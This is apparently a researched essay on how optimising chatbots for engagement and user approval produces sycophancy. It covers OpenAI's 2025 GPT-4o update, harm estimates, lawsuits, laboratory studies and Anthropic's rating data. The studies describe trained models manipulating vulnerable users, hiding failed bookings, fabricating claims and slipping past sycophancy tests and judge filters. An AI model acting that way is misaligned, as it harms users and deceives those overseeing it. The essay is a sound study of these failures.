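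But a larger test would have helped only if somebody had counted the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The dashboard showed retention automatically, but there was no count of conversations with signs of distress to compare with it.

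Measuring the flattery directly would have required much less data. If graders read 1,000 replies from each version and found unearned praise in 10% of the old ones and 15% of the new ones, the difference would be 50 replies, or 3.4 standard errors. This test cannot show whether praise hurts anyone, but it can detect a change in the model's behaviour long before a count of psychiatric crises could. The lack of a sycophancy evaluation was therefore a more serious problem than the size of the A/B test.

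### How much harm the update caused

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
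| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The figures describe how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT but don't show how many are in distress because of it. Mental illness is common with or without chatbots. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A service with 800 million users would have many such users even if it harmed none of them.

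Without a matching figure from the spring, nobody can tell from the October estimates whether GPT-4o made these states more common. OpenAI's safety team drew its sample after GPT-5's release in August, and that new default model was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The company also did the classifying itself, from what people typed, and some people in crisis don't mention it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be vulnerable, so it is consistent with a much lower count of people showing signs in one week.

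Individual cases show harm more directly but don't show how common it is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The journalists had no comparison group and could not know what would have happened to any one person without the chatbot. The cases justify concern because severe crises occurred alongside replies that reinforced them, but they can't be used to estimate how many crises ChatGPT caused.

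Very little of this evidence concerns HH itself, which was the default for less than a week. In March, Altman was already receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. That month, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April, began talking with the chatbot about suicide. The troubling pattern started before HH and continued through the spring and summer, when GPT-4o was still the default.

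OpenAI may hold better evidence. Its A/B test assigned people to HH at random, and the rollback sharply changed what hundreds of millions of people used. Comparing distress in conversations from the days before, during and after the release could give a rough estimate of the effect. OpenAI did not include such a comparison in its two accounts. It acknowledged that the behaviour raised safety concerns, including over mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but did not estimate how many people were harmed.

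The metric could plausibly lead to harm. A chatbot that tends to prolong conversations will produce more long ones, and OpenAI has admitted, as described earlier, that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also found that the heaviest users fared worst on average, though heavy use may be a result of distress as well as a cause. Nobody has published measurements of how much HH lengthened conversations, or of what happened in the additional long ones.

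### What OpenAI promised to change

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on imperfect measurements or staff judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. Somebody would still have had to decide that the team's feeling outweighed a favourable test, and the rule sets no threshold for how strong such a feeling must be.

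The company also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and improving its A/B experiments. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to tell users about small changes as well as large ones.

In its shorter notice, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and tire of later, but it would help less with dependence, which can look like lasting satisfaction.

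In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. She found that it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made meaningful improvements in that area.

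OpenAI's own results were similar. Platformer reports that 170 physicians and psychologists helped the company review more than 1,800 responses about mental health, and that they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from its October model than from GPT-4o. The experts disagreed with one another up to 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so the exact reduction is uncertain. These comparisons also measure the quality of answers, and harm may not fall by the same proportion as bad answers.

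OpenAI also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, OpenAI searches conversations for talk of self-harm, and parents can receive an alert if their child describes plans to hurt themselves. The company can use these searches to count at least one kind of distress that its dashboards had left out.

### The metric after the rollback

OpenAI kept the return rate as a measure of success. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats repeat visits as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful. They often are, but HH's users were also more likely to come back. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", a term that leaves unclear how it distinguishes healthy repeat visits from unhealthy ones.

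After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let people choose a friendlier personality. The same month Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal state of urgency. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

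The target gave teams a reason to favour whatever brought people back, half a year after OpenAI had traced a failure partly to how it had interpreted user approval. This doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to meet the target.

On 1 December Altman raised the urgency to "code red" in another memo, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through people familiar with the matter. He postponed work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT. Jacobs (2025), in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT as rival AI models*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the memo's three priorities were personalisation, speed and reliability, and the range of questions the chatbot can answer. The German site Dr. Web's *OpenAI in der Krise* adds that the memo called for better use of "user signals". That instruction would be notable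 after April, but Jacobs does not list it, and its only known source is a translated secondary report, which is too weak to support a conclusion.

By February 2026, Altman was telling employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026). It is unclear from the message whether the company met its target for daily users or what produced the growth. GPT-4o remained available to some users after it stopped being the default. OpenAI announced its retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), a report on one of the lawsuits over the model.

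### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The parents later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI shortened safety testing and lowered its protections against self-harm to favour engagement, and that it instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users brought up self-harm.

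OpenAI denies responsibility. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that, in a court filing that November, the company attributed the boy's actions to his misuse of ChatGPT. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times) quotes the company's argument that, to the extent that the tragedy had any attributable cause, his misuse or improper or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

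Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This allegation concerns the model's original release in 2024, so the documented objection to HH, which came about a year later, cannot by itself prove it.

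In *Order Re* (2026), California judge Murphy coordinated the cases on 3 February 2026 so that one court could handle them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve and summarises the eight described in the plaintiffs' request. Five of the eight are wrongful-death claims, and two concern minors. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) singles out the allegation of "sycophantic design", the claim that a system built to please and validate people is dangerous for vulnerable users. It also notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service. If a court agrees that a chatbot is not a product, product liability claims could fail before anyone examines how OpenAI chose its versions of ChatGPT.

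A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in the coordinated state proceeding. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to drop the federal suit because of the state one, finding the claims different enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

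Plaintiffs kept filing new suits through the autumn of 2026. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement without adequate safeguards for young people. The group expects all three suits to join the coordinated cases.

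Later that month the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death in February. They allege that GPT-4o guided her in giving up her medication without a doctor's approval. According to their complaint, her use of ChatGPT reached 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day. Any count of messages or daily users would record this as very strong engagement. IBTimes UK cautions that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional medical care and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

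OpenAI argued in a Florida federal court on 21 October that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). The company faces three suits there over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In separate suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI closed the attacker's account without warning the police. OpenAI has replied that the content did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT be placed in the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

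The coordinated cases were still before the San Francisco court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on 1 December. No ruling reported by then had decided whether GPT-4o's sycophancy caused a death, or whether OpenAI's pursuit of engagement had produced that sycophancy.

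## Experiments that train models on approval, sales and votes

The ChatGPT update combined several changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a laboratory, researchers can start with a model that behaves well, train it on one measure of success, and compare its behaviour before and after. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which came out five months before OpenAI's update, used the approval of simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated sales, votes and likes.

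### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. The researchers then repeated a loop:

1. The chatbot holds conversations that begin from a sample of these situations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
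3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The updated chatbot then starts again at step 1.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only individual examples labelled good or bad, which a thumbs button supplies. A simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. In each setting, the researchers trained until approval levelled off, then examined the version with the highest approval because a company would probably release that one.

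| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes an urge to drink, gamble or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the booking |
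| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To play down the dangers so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit is thinking of stealing medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and explains how to keep colleagues from noticing.

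Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. This surprised the researchers because the chatbot learned only from its own replies and had no harmful examples to copy. They suggest that the method amplified subtle differences between harmless replies when those differences raised the rating. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems even though the researchers spent less effort tuning their training.

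### When only 2% of users reward harm

In these first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people who seek therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to validation, while the others rated replies more sensibly. Each conversation began with notes that imitated a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. These notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

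When only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating everyone else properly. A hypothetical set of ratings shows why training favours this.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
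| Validates everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Validates gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Validating every user would sharply lower approval, so training discourages it. Validating only the gameable users raises average approval by 0.10. A manager would hardly notice that gain, and the chatbot would behave the same as before with the other 98% of users.

The researchers also wrote two versions of one user, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. They gave both to a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the dose. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it challenged the idea that he needed the drug. This is unusually good evidence that training caused the harmful advice,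 because the chatbot and the request were the same in both cases and the replies differed according to what each kind of user had rewarded in training.

Telling the chatbot that a user is gullible makes targeting easy, so the researchers tried weaker clues, with gameable users making up half the population. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to validate people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with the same words, and the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so its mistakes harmed some users who had never rewarded such behaviour. These runs do not show how well a chatbot could find a group as small as 2% of users from faint clues.

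The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, a pattern they call "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They needed an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer. But a company that checks its chatbot's reasoning for bad intentions could be wrongly reassured.

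### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether a chatbot's accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

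Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had been gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The chatbot was therefore still locally safe by these tests. But a quiz question doesn't involve a vulnerable user or an urge for the chatbot to validate, so the chatbot has no occasion to show what it has learned.

A more suitable test would use conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has, and a judge that can detect the problem. Other language models could identify the harmful therapy and politics replies but often missed the subtler nudges in the booking and advice settings. Another approach is to measure the effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain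 and India. The experiments record manipulative cues in a model's replies and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They evaluate existing models and do not train them on users' approval.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. Scores on the public tests improved, however, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that its safeguard was working.

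The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

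In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The researchers had explicitly told the judge that hiding an error from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through. Users discover a false confirmation when they arrive at the airport, but they may never learn that the tool failed if the chatbot talks them out of the trip.

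In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Training on approval still rewarded validation, as in the earlier safety-screen calculation, and the judge only limited which examples of validation the chatbot could learn from.

### How much the simulation can establish

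The experiment is clearly artificial. A language model plays the user, the booking tool always fails, and simulated users who take a harmful risk have a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. They reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of real users would need to reward harmful answers for it to emerge. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but the size of that minority and what its members reward remain unknown.

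They did not use real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in conversations about addiction or violence, possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions. Ordinary users reveal more about themselves than those evaluators did, so a model trained on their feedback has more information to exploit.

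Two other limits affect how far the results apply to a product like ChatGPT. Approval was the whole reward in the basic experiment, while OpenAI combined thumbs data with other signals. Conversations in the main runs also lasted at most two turns. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no significant additional harm. The results are therefore strong evidence that training on approval can cause targeted harm, but weak evidence about long conversations.

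### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou used simulated choices between two texts instead of ratings. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, who each read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. The researchers used the same procedure for campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and for social media posts based on news articles.

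The experiments compared two ways of training a model on audience feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on whichever of two texts most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before producing that text. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two texts. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. Both had instructions to stay faithful to the source while making the text appealing.

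After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. "6.3% more sales" means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

GPT-4o checked each text for misconduct by answering a yes-or-no question. A sales pitch counted as deceptive if it involved conduct likely to be an unfair or deceptive business practice. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no such material. In campaign statements and social media posts, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article reported at least 78. GPT-4o also checked campaign statements for populist language and posts for encouragement of unsafe acts.

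### The base rates behind the percentages

The abstract reports 6.3% more sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement on social media alongside 188.6% more disinformation. Only the two social media figures come from the same training run. The sales gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election experiment, the vote gain comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The table groups the results by run.

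| Training run | Share of choices won | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
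| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Misconduct here means deception in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. Most texts contained none, either before or after training. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. By the rough method used earlier for the A/B test, that difference is only half a standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation, from 58 statements to 71, is about one standard error. The rise in social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

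The evidence for a general pattern is that misconduct increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across the two models, two training methods and five kinds of misconduct. The comparisons are not independent, since both training methods share the same untrained baseline, but chance alone would rarely produce so many increases.

Misconduct can't account for most of the competitive success that El and Zou describe as coming at the cost of alignment. Llama with text feedback produced deceptive pitches 0.32 percentage points more often and won 5.9 points more than an even split. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would have added about 0.3 points. By the same calculation, misconduct accounts for at most 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. Clearer or livelier writing may explain the rest.

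Misconduct can also rise when training doesn't make a model more successful. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but simulated customers chose its pitches only 50.1% of the time. The increase may be noise, or the fine-tuning itself may have made the model less careful with its sources. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would separate that effect from the influence of customers' preferences, which a comparison with the untrained model alone can't do.

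### Judges and audiences in the sales experiment

The misconduct scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments. The researchers checked these by hand on 20 examples for each of the five questions and found good agreement on four questions. On unsafe encouragement, GPT-4o missed four of the ten examples that people considered harmful. Ten negative examples per question are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which could account for a large part of the 2.28% baseline in sales. False alarms would produce an increase after training only if the new style of writing triggered them more often.

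The "disinformation" question also misses any false claim that doesn't include a number, and it counts correct figures that the model learned elsewhere as disinformation. Populist language may express a candidate's sincere views, but El and Zou defend counting it as misalignment when a model adopts it only because it wins approval.

The first simulated audience consisted largely of biographical sketches, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Trained models again won more often. Deceptive marketing rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. On social media, disinformation rose by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the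 other three runs. The behavior that training selects for therefore depends on the audience.

El and Zou also tested whether the sales gain held with people. Across 49 products, 38 participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test overstates the certainty somewhat because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them. The close match suggests that simulated customers can be used to predict which pitches people like. The experiment is weak evidence on whether people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would be deceptive.

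Real audiences might reduce the problem. As El and Zou acknowledge, people know things that are not in a product description and can punish a seller who makes up claims. Buyers also return disappointing products, which a single simulated choice leaves out. But people may start delegating shopping to AI agents. The real audience would then also be a language model, and the simulation would be more realistic.

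### Later experiments

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a variant of the therapy experiment with a useful control. GPT-4o-mini simulated users with either benign or "biased" attitudes in 50 therapy scenarios and rated the replies for user satisfaction. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the ratings, varying the share of biased users. They scored the trained models on DeceptionBench, which measures whether a model's final answers contradict its own reasoning.

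With no biased users, the trained model's deception rate was 27.9%. With 10% biased users, it was 31.1% under the method Williams and colleagues had used, and with only biased users it was 32.2%. Since all these models went through the same kind of training, fine-tuning alone cannot explain the differences. The effect is modest, though, and the rate was slightly lower at 20% biased users than at 10%. The effect appeared on a general test of deception, whereas the earlier sycophancy and toxicity tests had often shown no effect. Hu and colleagues note that studies with real users are still needed.

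*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The model acts as a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and has three turns to convince a simulated juror. The reward is essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model can check whether the prosecutor has invented anything.

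After 100 training steps with a juror whose belief started at 10%, the average increase in that belief had grown from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. The models went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. They also invented more claims after training when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

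Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false. Teaching them to recognise fabrications brought their accuracy close to perfect but hardly reduced the number of misaligned tactics they used.

Instructions and examples of honest persuasion helped at first, but further training on the juror's belief removed much of the benefit. Subtracting points for each misaligned tactic worked better. After 200 steps, this had reduced the number of such tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. But the juror's shift in belief improved by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 75% and 130% in the runs without penalties. Adding honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved this trade-off. The models that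 Wei and colleagues trained were small, and a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, set the penalties and counted the remaining misconduct. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from tactics that this model fails to recognise.

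## Which Claude conversations users rate highly

In the laboratory experiments, language models played the users whose approval shaped the chatbot. Some of the most direct evidence about real users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service by how much they might distort a user's thinking. They then checked whether the worrying conversations in a separate, user-rated set got more or fewer thumbs-up than the rest. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

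### Disempowerment potential

A conversation disempowers people, in the study's sense, if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work. They might begin to care about job titles when they actually value creative work. Or they might send a cover letter as Claude wrote it, although it leaves out their real reasons for applying.

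A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to such harm. They compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their illness, which creates potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses it. The study distinguishes three forms:

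- Reality distortion potential: Claude's answers could give the user false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

Each form has four levels, from none to severe. Suppose a user hears clicking from a smart TV and thinks a neighbour is spying through it. If Claude agrees and recommends unplugging the set immediately, the conversation is rated as having moderate reality distortion potential. The rating would be severe if Claude confirmed over a long conversation that a user's dead mother was sending instructions about money.

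### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

The main sample came from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models do the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discards conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user has malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.
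2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining conversation on the three forms of potential. It also rates four factors that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.
3. Opus describes what happened in the flagged conversations, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The researchers read these summaries and never see the conversations themselves.

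In a check of 50 conversations, Opus's labels matched human labels exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one form of potential.

### How often it occurred

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
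| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A test set made up mostly of coding questions would therefore contain very few such cases.

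The severe rates are so low that classification errors could account for much of them. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave that label to 1% of the conversations that passed the screening, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The summaries describe recognisable patterns, such as Claude replying "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of surveillance by relatives and intelligence agencies, but language models also wrote the summaries. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

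Most often, the user brought a suspicion, Claude validated it, and the user built on the answer and asked for more. Claude rarely invented the false belief itself. This pattern resembles the therapy experiments described earlier, in which simulated users rewarded a chatbot for supporting what they already wanted to do.

### The thumbs-up result

When Claude's users give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives its text. The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in the same way. For all three forms of potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This was true in every subject area, so a different mix of topics does not explain it.

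The comparison doesn't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. For example, a user who calls Claude "Master" might give a thumbs-up to almost anything it writes.

The classification may create part of the gap. Under the rules Opus followed, severe reality distortion means the user rarely or never pushes back, and a user who stays critical throughout generally does not count as a case. People who argue with Claude are presumably less likely to give it a thumbs-up, so this tends to put contented users in the flagged group and leave some dissatisfied ones in the baseline. That would raise the flagged group's ratings even if validation had no effect on ratings.

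Raters are also unusual users. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found ratings in only about 2% of conversations. Claude's rated conversations also seem to differ in content from ordinary ones. About 22% of a set of 5,000 rated conversations passed the screening step, three times the share in the December sample.

This is a serious problem for any claim about what Claude's users prefer in general. It matters less for what a thumbs metric would select, because a company using the metric counts the votes of exactly these people.

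Thumbs ratings may also miss some of the worst experiences. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave participants scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. When they thought a scenario could be harmful, some skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. If Claude's users do the same, some harmful conversations won't get the thumbs-down that would lower their score.

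The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify its cause. They suggest that better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people send a thumbs-down about broken code and personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations. What a thumbs-up rate measures could then change even if Claude handled personal questions the same way as before.

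The study does not show that Anthropic caused this behaviour by training Claude on thumbs ratings. It warns that such ratings would create a bad incentive if a company trained on them, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across its model generations, but acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

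### Ratings before and after regret

Some transcripts contain signs that harm has already happened. For example, a user might return to say they regret sending a message that Claude drafted. Sharma and colleagues call this actualised disempowerment. In the December sample, they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no signs of distorted value judgments in that sample, but they did find some in the conversations that users had rated.

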